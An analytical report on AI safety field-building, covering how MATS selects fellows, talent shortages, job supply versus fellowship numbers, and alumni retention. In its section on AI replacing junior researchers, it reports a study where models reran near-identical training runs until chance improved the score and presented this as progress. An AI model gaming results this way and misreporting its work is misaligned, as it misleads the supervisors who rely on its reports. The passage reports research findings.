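Adding other information to the coding score improves prediction somewhat. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the score with education, technical background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks for factors such as publications and research independence. These features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across the three cohorts. The overview summarises these results as "at most ~25%", which two of the figures exceed.

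But the true figures are probably lower than the reported ones. Each comes from fewer than 70 fellows, and any set of features will fit a small group partly by chance. As a rule of thumb, *k* useless features will explain about *k* / (*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* people. The first cohort had three to five features and 57 fellows, so chance alone would explain 5% to 9% of the variation, and the reported 8% may be due entirely to chance. For the later cohorts, with seven to nine features, chance would explain 11% to 17%.

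An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal of good work. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* links it to mentors' ratings and, unsurprisingly, to publications after the programme.

MATS also has one outside check on the summer 2026 score. Anthropic designed a take-home test for the group of streams its researchers lead, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares 87 applicants' test results with their MATS scores. The correlation was 0.05, practically zero. However, only strong applicants reached the test, and a sample of 87 can't rule out a correlation of up to about 0.26.

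A separate test of research taste looks more promising. Applicants read about a fictional research problem, suggest explanations and decide what to investigate first. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Test results barely correlated with the main score, so the test seems to measure something different. MATS doesn't yet know whether it predicts good research or only what mentors like to see.

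### Why these correlations can mislead

All of these comparisons with mentors' ratings are hard to interpret because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. A selection measure may look uninformative among those people even if it helps to identify the best applicants. Height, for example, is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball league, because nearly everyone in the league is tall, but a coach who ignored height when recruiting would end up with a weaker team.

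Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and it can be severe. Suppose a score correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, so it explains 25% of the variation in performance. If MATS admitted the top 5.7% on that score alone, and scores followed a bell curve, the correlation among fellows would fall to about 0.2. The score would then explain less than 5% of the variation among fellows, even though it was a good way to choose them.

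MATS considers more than one score, so the real restriction is milder, but selecting on several scores introduces a different distortion. Weak coders who get into MATS are usually unusually strong in another area, such as their research record. Comparisons among fellows can therefore hide the benefit of coding skill or even make it look harmful.

Mentors' ratings are also an imprecise measure of research ability. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four ratings. A fellow with high marks for research execution tends to get high marks for commitment to the mission too. This could be a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone colours every specific judgement, or some fellows may simply be good at everything. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.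 If the ratings partly reflect how well a fellow and mentor got on, no application could predict them very well. Mentors also vary in strictness, and they rate fellows they chose themselves.

For the same reason, it's hard to tell whether fellows are getting better. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* lists mentor ratings among the measures that have consistently risen, but MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for four successive cohorts, which is close to flat. Mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, in which case even a large improvement would barely show.

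The author suggests that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. This is reasonable, since the test takes up applicants' time and adds little to the main score. But the data don't show that MATS could safely admit people who can't code. MATS could test this by admitting a few applicants at random from just below the cut-off, which would also help measure the programme's impact.

### Do other fields choose any better?

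Selective research programmes in medicine have had similar trouble predicting who will do well. MD-PhD programmes train doctors to do research and take about eight years. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 graduates of 80 such programmes. College grades, scores on the medical school entrance exam and the gap between college and medical school didn't predict how quickly people finished or whether they ended up in research-friendly workplaces. At two universities, even the admissions committees' overall scores, which took interviews into account, didn't help predict who dropped out.

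Range restriction could explain some of this, since the study included only people who had been admitted. Brass and colleagues acknowledge that the committee scores may have covered too narrow a range. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) avoided much of this problem by studying a Vanderbilt University programme that collected applicants' scores on the GRE, a standard test for graduate school, but ignored them when choosing students. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and still didn't predict how they did in their biomedical PhDs. This is only one programme, but it suggests that some popular measures really are poor guides to research ability.

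Research on ordinary hiring is more encouraging. Common hiring methods remain useful, though they predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that psychologists had often overcorrected for range restriction, so a weak correlation doesn't always hide a strong relationship. According to SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, the same work suggests that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may be the best predictor. Giving all finalists the same interview might help MATS more than adjusting the formula further, though nobody has shown this for AI safety research.

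### What it costs to apply

MATS says most people finish the first form in one to two hours, but later stages take much longer. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one successful applicant for autumn 2026 describes spending 35 to 40 hours on the process. More than half of that time went on 14 essay questions for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. The applicant scored a poor 435 out of 600 on that round's coding test and had no machine-learning experience on their CV. They now advise others to apply to three to five streams and think about 24 hours would have been enough.

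The hours spent applying add up over thousands of applicants. If everyone who applied for summer 2026 spent an hour and a half on the first form, and the 804 finalists each spent 15 hours on the rest (a guess), the total is about 15,000 hours. That is roughly 120 hours for every offer, and more than a quarter of the time that 120 fellows spend working in a 12-week programme. Some of the effort is useful practice in thinking about research, but people who repeat the process for several fellowships lose a lot of time they could have spent on a project.

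The average acceptance rate of 5.7% is a poor guide to any one applicant's chances. On the empirical track, streams ranked 29% of the applicants in the top fifth by score but only about 2% of those in the bottom three-fifths. Strong applicants shouldn't be put off by the low average, and weak ones would benefit from hearing early that they need more experience.

Badly planned application processes also make selection less accurate. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow who applied to seven programmes complains that fellowships set their second-round deadlines on the same weekend and don't say in advance how much work each round involves. This favours people with more free time, such as students, over people with full-time jobs. Monitoring software also cancelled one of the fellow's timed test sessions without explanation. Fellowships could easily add a practice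 session and a second weekend.

The loss to the field is harder to measure, because some rejected people leave without telling anyone. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying for a university's introductory fellowship, lost interest after being rejected and went into ordinary machine-learning engineering. This is one anecdote, and he might have left anyway. But turning people away from an introductory course seems especially wasteful when another discussion group is easy to run. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside report that some people who barely got into a student fellowship at Yale became extremely engaged in the effective altruism group that ran it. They found no correlation between application scores and later engagement, and tentatively advised groups with enough capacity to be less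 selective. Range restriction weakens their evidence too, but their advice is sensible where places are easy to add.

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some returning applicants had presumably improved, while others may have been strong all along and more determined than the people who gave up.

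### Language models as reviewers

Language models save mentors a lot of reading. One popular interpretability stream received 396 applications and ranked five people. Reading every application at ten minutes each would take 66 hours, more than the 24 or so that a mentor might spend with a fellow during the programme.

A model could reject good people before any mentor sees them. For each finalist and stream, MATS's model recommended whether the application should advance. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended advancing 97.7% of the applications that streams later ranked. But it recommended advancing 91% of all applications, and those were only slightly more likely to be ranked than the average application (3.0% compared with 2.8%).

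The model's finer grades were more useful. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applications it marked "strong advance", 2.1% of those marked "lean advance" and 0.7% of those marked "lean reject". But these figures cover only people who reached the last stage, so we can't tell from them how many of the roughly 1,400 others were promising researchers. MATS could ask mentors to read a random sample of those applications. *Competency-based application review*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a more cautious system for medical schools. An AI marks each application and highlights its evidence, then committee members confirm or change the marks.

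MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer about AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. The flagged applicants may have been weaker to begin with, and detectors also make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English. It would be fairer for MATS to state clearly what help it allows than to penalise people because a detector flagged them.

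Tests need clear rules as well. MATS flagged 24 people for cheating with AI on the research-taste test. Their average score matched that of the highest-rated group, so MATS would have treated them as some of its best candidates if it had relied on scores alone. Mentors ranked only three of the 24.

### What to do with good people who don't get in

Rejection letters often tell people that they were impressive without helping them get in anywhere else. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising people they reject. Each letter would give the person's specific strengths and weaknesses, explain why the fellowship had no place for them and include their application answers. Other programmes could then fast-track them instead of repeating the whole review. This works only if programmes trust each other's judgement,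 so a large one such as MATS, Astra or Anthropic Fellows would probably have to start the practice.

An easier improvement is to tailor rejection letters to how close applicants came to being selected. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* draws on letters from 26 organisations and recommends at least two versions. People who need much more preparation would get pointers to introductory material and an invitation to stay in touch. Those who narrowly missed out would be told so, learn what the selectors value most and be invited to something concrete, such as a hackathon.

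MATS could start with the 63 people whom its streams ranked for summer 2026 but whom it put on the waiting list. Mentors wanted to work with them, and the selection data give little reason to think they would have done much worse than the people just above them. With their permission, MATS could send their names and applications to other fellowships on the day it makes its offers. It should share only recommendations, because if it shared rejections too, one programme's mistake could hurt someone's chances at all the others.

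## Which skills are in short supply?

Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job in AI safety. Many promising people can't find one, yet employers say they struggle to fill vacancies. Both can be true because most fellows are early in their careers, while employers mainly want experienced people.

Much of the evidence comes from John Teichman of MATS Research, whose main finding is that the field has too few senior people who can supervise juniors. In the last quarter of 2025, he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and concentrated on technical work, so the findings on governance jobs rest on fewer conversations. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives few numbers. MATS also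 trains people for these employers and has an interest in what they want, although the shortage of senior people is an awkward finding for a programme full of newcomers.

### Why employers want people who need no supervision

A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers, who can each mentor three people, and enough money to hire ten. After the sixth hire, every new junior takes mentoring time away from the others. The organisation therefore starts looking instead for someone who can set a research agenda and work alone from the first week.

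Few candidates can do that, and sorting out the problems caused by a bad hire uses up the same scarce senior time. Employers therefore want strong evidence before they commit. Interviews and degrees provide little of it, and a paper with several authors doesn't show who had the ideas. The employers Teichman spoke to relied most on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on a reference from a colleague whose standards they knew. One employer said that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so ordinary academic references didn't help much.

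This makes fellowships valuable to employers, because a mentor can watch someone work for three months. It also makes the shortage hard to end. Hiring only self-sufficient people is sensible for each organisation, but it is bad for the field because it adds little to the future supply of supervisors, who learn to supervise partly by being supervised as juniors.

Employers disagreed about how to assess people better. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. A cheaper proposal is for mentors to give every fellow a structured evaluation at the end of the programme, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This is worth trying, but MATS's mentors already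 tend to rate a fellow similarly on every quality, so an employer may learn little more from four marks than from one.

Some large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people but couldn't get permission for more posts. At frontier AI companies, some safety jobs are very hard to train for outside the company. Engineers in these jobs turn research ideas into changes to a working product. They have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Fellows have a better chance of getting the companies' research jobs, particularly if they know a speciality such as model evaluation.

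### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three rough types. Iterators run experiments quickly and develop ideas within an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help others get more done by managing research, coordinating projects or explaining technical results to people who can act on them. In AI control, for example, a Connector might propose a new way to contain an untrustworthy model, an Iterator would test it on current models, and an Amplifier would keep the team on schedule and brief a government on the results.

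Employers currently want mainly Iterators. But most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. He later added that AI companies still hire Iterators but increasingly want them to have exceptional research taste. Demand for Amplifiers is also growing as organisations expand, especially in governance.

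These are forecasts by busy managers, and nobody has properly checked the previous ones. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 version had held up, Teichman said he hadn't formally assessed it but thought it had the general direction right. A greater need for Connectors may also not lead to many vacancies for them. Most organisations have been founded by one person with a new agenda, who then hired others to carry it out, and an employer can't easily advertise for an idea it hasn't thought of. A programme that trains Connectors should therefore probably help them raise money as well as find jobs.

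### Shortages role by role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) covers a wider range of jobs. Weronika Zurek collected everything she could find on hiring and training from roughly the previous three years, and interviewed five senior operations staff. She had worked in AI safety for only four months, and warned that much of her material came from a few organisations, particularly MATS. She agrees with Teichman that senior researchers are scarce, but this is weak confirmation because his interviews were one of her main sources. She adds that research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one needn't be a great researcher.

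**Security specialists.** The evidence for this shortage is firmer because it includes a count of vacancies. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers important, so the share across all AI company jobs may be lower. Zurek found very few programmes that trained people for this work. At least one has started since, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals called M3, which is listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Zurek was unsure how long the shortage would last, given the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such models could do some of the defenders' work, but they also lead to more attacks.

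**People who know both technology and policy** are in short supply. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how a government works. They don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials write a regulation. Much of this is hard to learn from books, so employers look for experience inside government. They also want people who can work with opponents and accept a partial win. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some governments require citizenship or a security clearance, which narrows the field further.

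Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance and guessed that they train several hundred people a year. Most had plenty of applicants, yet at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. This could mean that suitable candidates are scarce, or that selectors are too cautious. Many technical fellowships also left places empty, which makes excessive caution more plausible. She was least confident about policy, because the most comprehensive public account of what employers want dated from 2023.

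**Heads of operations and chiefs of staff** are the scarcest operations staff. Without one, an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers even if it has the money. Employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced managers with little interest in AI safety. Programme managers and people who run recruitment also usually need to know the field, but organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from almost anywhere. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship attracted only a few qualified applicants.

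Employers may be causing some of this shortage themselves. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional community. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of people in similar work, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. In a smaller set of interviews in 2026, several senior staff said that an experienced manager could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas good professional judgement takes years to develop. Other field-builders doubt that weeks are enough. Employers could test this fairly cheaply by hiring a few experienced outsiders and paying them to study the field for their first month.

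**Grantmakers.** Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them quite junior. Critics complain that people who fund policy work have seldom done advocacy themselves. One grantmaker responded that the field loses a senior person's existing work when they move into grantmaking, and that advocates learn less from experience than one might expect because the feedback they get is so slow and unclear. Zurek notes that this grantmaker had also started young. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. Zurek suspects that teams couldn't grow much faster without losing quality, though neither funder has said so.

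Zurek thinks the field probably needs more **founders and leaders** but found no solid evidence for this. A shortage of leaders is easy to miss because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty, leaving no visible vacancy. Incubators, which help people start organisations, haven't published whether they lack good founders. Zurek also found almost no public information about hiring at policy organisations or at foundations other than Coefficient Giving.

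### Are there enough jobs for the fellows?

Training capacity has grown quickly, mostly for researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others would train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Zurek gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 for research fellowships.

The known AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. Annual growth of 21% would add 231 posts in a year, or one for every 8.7 research fellows. Growth of 30% would add 330 posts, or one for every 6.1. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the assumptions.

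| Size of field | Growth in a year | New posts | Research fellows per new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 21% | 231 | 8.7 |
| 1,100 | 30% | 330 | 6.1 |
| 1,100 | 40% | 440 | 4.5 |
| 1,100 | 100% | 1,100 | 1.8 |
| 2,200 | 40% | 880 | 2.3 |

Not all of the new posts are for researchers, and experienced people from outside will take some of them. But departures also create openings. If a tenth of the 1,100 left each year, that would add 110 vacancies and lower the first ratio from 8.7 to 5.9.

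These figures look incompatible with the high placement rates that programmes report. MATS, for instance, says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found new posts within a year, the field would have to grow by 1,600 people, or 145%.

The field probably has more people than the headcount includes and is growing faster than 30%. Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its spending on AI safety in 2026, which should pay for many new jobs. But organisations can take on juniors only where someone has time to supervise them, so staff numbers may rise much more slowly than grants.

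Repeat fellows explain a little more, since about 12% of the fellows in the nine-programme dataset had already done another fellowship. At that rate, 2,000 places would go to around 1,750 newcomers, which is still more than five newcomers for each new post at 30% growth. Loose definitions may matter more, because someone with a short research grant, a PhD place or a second fellowship can count as working on AI safety without filling a permanent job. Some fellows are students who return to their degrees and aren't looking for work yet.

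The most important difference may be timing. MATS's figure describes people who trained when there were far fewer fellows, and MATS is unusually prestigious, so the figure is a poor guide to the chances of someone who finished a less well-known programme in 2026. Unless hiring has accelerated dramatically, that person probably faces much stiffer competition. Programmes should publish results for recent cohorts separately so that applicants can see this. Zurek concluded that new research programmes would still be worthwhile if they brought in senior people or filled specific gaps. The arithmetic supports her, since another large programme for beginners would mostly add to the number of people competing for the same jobs.

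### Will AI replace junior researchers?

AI could make the queue even longer. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how work at Anthropic changes as employees gain experience. They start by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified, then design their own approach to a goal they are given, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. AI is most useful for the specified tasks. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

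The employers in Teichman's interviews expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone has to rewrite later. AI therefore raises the standard that newcomers have to meet. Teaching a junior also takes time that a senior researcher could spend checking an AI agent's experiments, and the agent is cheaper and gets through more work.

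Some people draw a much stronger conclusion, that field-builders should already be spending less on introductory courses. One commentator, who expects AI to outperform top human experts around 2028, guesses that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research, because the models will improve faster than they do.

The argument depends on how long newcomers take to become useful, and on whether they contribute through research. Defenders of field-building reply that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. They also think much of the field's impact comes from explaining the risks, advising governments and helping countries or companies cooperate, and that work doesn't require anyone to be better than a model at running experiments. The commentator accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy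 and communications, but pointed out that researchers gain little from mentoring someone who can't help with their research.

Recent tests give some support to the pessimists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Each person or model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming, to separate judgement from coding ability. The study compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours on a chip and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was two.

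Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would become eight to 32 times as efficient during the nine to 15 months of a MATS fellowship and its extension. The quality of their final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, and at that rate would improve by a factor of about 1.5 to two over the same period.

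The problems in TasteVal were more clearly defined than most research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions and gave participants a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from luck. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a truly new idea, but the human experts didn't produce one either.

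Models did worse on a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for speed, and Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, then presented the result as progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A supervisor who trusted either write-up would have been badly misled. Newer models also fell short of the human method, even though they probably knew the paper. This is only one task, and models are improving quickly.

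Models also seem weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing, the skill that Teichman's interviewees most wanted and found hardest to teach. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models shared experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. Researchers can disagree about good ideas for years, so a model that matches their preferences isn't necessarily right.

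AI is nevertheless changing how much experienced teams can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

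Employers are already recruiting more senior people. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants need no background in machine learning, because Anthropic thinks the most important skills are now framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. The UK government was also looking for senior staff. In October 2026, the eight entries on the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* page included two for team leads, one for a senior engineer and an invitation to potential research directors.

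Hiring established scientists is probably the fastest way to get more supervisors, since they have already spent years learning to run a research group. Juniors who can spot a result that is due to chance, repeat an experiment properly and explain what an AI agent got wrong would still save a senior researcher time, even if the agent writes better code. Fellowships could teach these skills by giving fellows AI-written research with hidden mistakes and grading them on what they find. Juniors who can only carry out experiments designed by others have much worse prospects, and three months of practice at this no longer prepares them well for a job.

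## Where do trained people go, and do they stay in safety work?

Counts of former fellows usually find that about 80% of those traced work in AI safety, but the people who stayed in the field are probably the easiest to trace. Most counts also treat someone on a short research grant the same as someone with a permanent job.

### What MATS knows about its former fellows

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

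The 78% figure covers only the 46% who replied to the survey. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if none of the other 54% worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to work on alignment as those who did, the overall share was about 57%.

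A smaller follow-up was less encouraging. About five months after the 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who had taken part. Eleven worked full time on AI safety and four more did some safety-related work. Three had no job, which MATS considered a partial failure of its preparation for life after the programme. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were doing PhDs.

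The same arithmetic gives the lowest and highest possible shares for each group:

| Group and definition | Asked | Replied | Share of replies | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, including independent research | About 157 | 72 | 78% | 36–90% |
| First four programmes, jobs and internships only | About 157 | 72 | 49% | 23–77% |
| 2024 extension, full-time safety work | 36 | 18 | 61% | 31–81% |

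MATS later gave the 80% figure for alumni who graduated before 2025, and said 10% of them had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. The 80% figure may rest on better data than the survey, because MATS said in 2024 that it was also looking up where each person worked, which is usually public.

But MATS has since used the same 80% figure for different groups of people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd gave it for all 446 fellows so far. Later that year, MATS's website gave it for "alumni" with no date limit, next to a total of more than 527 people trained. Perhaps the share really did stay at 80%, or MATS reused an old figure. Which fellows are included matters because many recent ones are still on an extension of six or 12 months, and counting them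 as working in AI safety partly measures how many people are still at MATS.

### A survey that looks wrong

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS ran another voluntary survey and got 123 replies, of which the published analysis covers 106. Adding up the results for each cohort puts about 101 people (95%) at AI safety organisations and 86 (81%) at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some could be, since a safety team at Anthropic might count as both, but that is a very large overlap, and in Clay's LinkedIn data, described below, most former fellows who work in AI safety are at nonprofits.

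The breakdown by cohort is even harder to believe. Of the 33 people in the analysis from the summer 2025 programme and its extension, 31 supposedly worked at a frontier AI company, although they had barely finished the main programme when MATS surveyed them. All four respondents from the 2024 extension supposedly did too, yet only one of the 18 people in the earlier follow-up had joined such a company by December 2024. The analyst may have mistakenly counted mentors' employers or misread the survey answers. These figures need outside confirmation before they can support the claim that MATS mainly supplies staff to AI companies.

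### Other programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses 647 LinkedIn profiles, which also show how people move between fellowships, to estimate that around 80% of former fellows from nine programmes work in AI safety. Clay acknowledges that the estimate is rough. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit".

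Clay could include only people who had posted about their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to an ordinary software job has less reason to mention three months of AI safety research, so the missing people are probably less likely to work in the field. The agreement with MATS's 80% also offers limited reassurance, because MATS fellows make up a third of the profiles and the other eight programmes would have to average about 80% as well. Two readers found the overall figure surprisingly high, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all the programmes did as well as MATS.

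Introductory courses have lower rates. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot's courses for nearly 1,000 people working full-time in AI safety, about 14% of the 7,000 or more people BlueDot had reached. That is a respectable share for introductory courses, though many of these people were presumably heading for the field already.

Reports from the ARENA bootcamp are mostly about what participants intend to do. ARENA found that six of the 26 people who finished in June 2026 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying and five planned to apply later. Of the 29 participants in the previous course, which ended in February 2026, four were in hiring processes and 24 were applying or planned to.

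ARENA bases these reports on surveys taken at the start and on the last day of the course, when enthusiasm is likely to be highest. Emailing the same people a year later would take little effort and be much more informative.

### What counts as working in AI safety?

In the MATS survey, the share of people counted as working in AI safety depends heavily on the definition, falling from 78% to 49% when independent researchers are excluded. Kidd first described MATS's 80% as people with permanent jobs, then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. He also said that 98% of former fellows were employed in some capacity, but that figure doesn't measure how many work in AI safety.

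Many cases are hard to classify. One former MATS fellow was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a PhD and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. Clay's nine programmes include Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI, and a reporter who writes about AI companies might well do more for safety than a researcher whose papers go unread.

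A strict definition of working in AI safety might require someone to spend at least half their working time on reducing severe risks from AI, with pay secured for the next year. A looser one would add students, volunteers and people on short grants. Both are reasonable. A funder who wants to know whether fellows are still interested in AI safety can use the loose definition, while an applicant who wants to know whether they could earn a living in the field needs the strict one. Programmes could easily publish separate counts of employees, grant holders, students and people looking for work, so that readers could apply either definition.

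### Why people leave or stay

People probably change employers over pay more often than they leave safety work over it. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that frontier AI companies pay their safety researchers as much as their other researchers, and that even a junior software engineer there might earn around $350,000. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, earn $100,000 to $170,000. Kidd was giving rough figures from memory, but they imply that someone could at least double their salary by moving from FAR.AI to a company's safety team. Some nonprofits try to compete, and Kidd believed that METR offered over $300,000 for most jobs.

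A researcher who makes this move still counts as working in AI safety, so the 80% doesn't change. The field may still lose something, because an outside evaluator can criticise a company more freely than its own employees can. A safety researcher who grows disillusioned at a frontier company could also move to well-paid capabilities work there.

**Short grants** are a more direct reason to leave. About three in ten of the former fellows in MATS's 2024 survey were independent researchers, who typically have to reapply for funding every few months or every year. One respondent had been applying for years to any safety job that fitted their constraints, and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". In the extension cohort, most fellows considering independent research worried about its stability. Some had to think about computing costs as well as living expenses.

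Independent researchers also have no manager to tell them that an experiment won't work, and no colleagues working alongside them. One former fellow called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited friends from MATS with keeping them committed. In the 2024 survey, 46% of respondents wanted more connections to possible collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations.

A job at a big company doesn't necessarily solve this. Kidd said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people under them, and one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting each of 18 people for half an hour a week would take nine hours.

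**Visas** limit the options of people from outside the United States, because many of the jobs are around San Francisco. London is easier for short stays, since independent researchers can get a visa for up to six months, whereas visitors to the United States can typically stay for only three. Nearly half of the 2024 extension fellows worked remotely, mainly because of visas or for personal reasons. A fellow who returns to a country with few AI safety researchers, such as India, may remain just as committed but have nobody nearby to work with.

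Evidence about burnout is mostly anecdotal. Some extension fellows struggled with motivation, although none dropped out. One former fellow said MATS had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, which slowed their interest. People like this are probably the least likely to answer a survey, so burnout could be much more common than the replies suggest.

The personal risk also puts people off, and one commentator has proposed a kind of insurance for those who leave good jobs to start field-building projects. A funder would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years if the project failed and the founder couldn't find another decent job. At worst that would cost $120,000 to $300,000 a person, but most founders would probably find work within months. A similar promise could help researchers leaving secure jobs, particularly those with families.

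Leaving safety work can be the right choice. A critic of field-building describes meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI whatever their skills or experience, including some with long records in other good causes. If a public health expert tries a fellowship, finds that research doesn't suit them and returns to public health, they have made a sensible decision. A programme that reported this as a failure would have an incentive to talk people into staying.

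### How long do they stay?

Nobody has published how many fellows are still in AI safety one, two or three years after their programme. Clay lists this among the questions that could be answered with his data but haven't been yet. The gap is serious because the main argument for recruiting someone is that they will contribute years of work.

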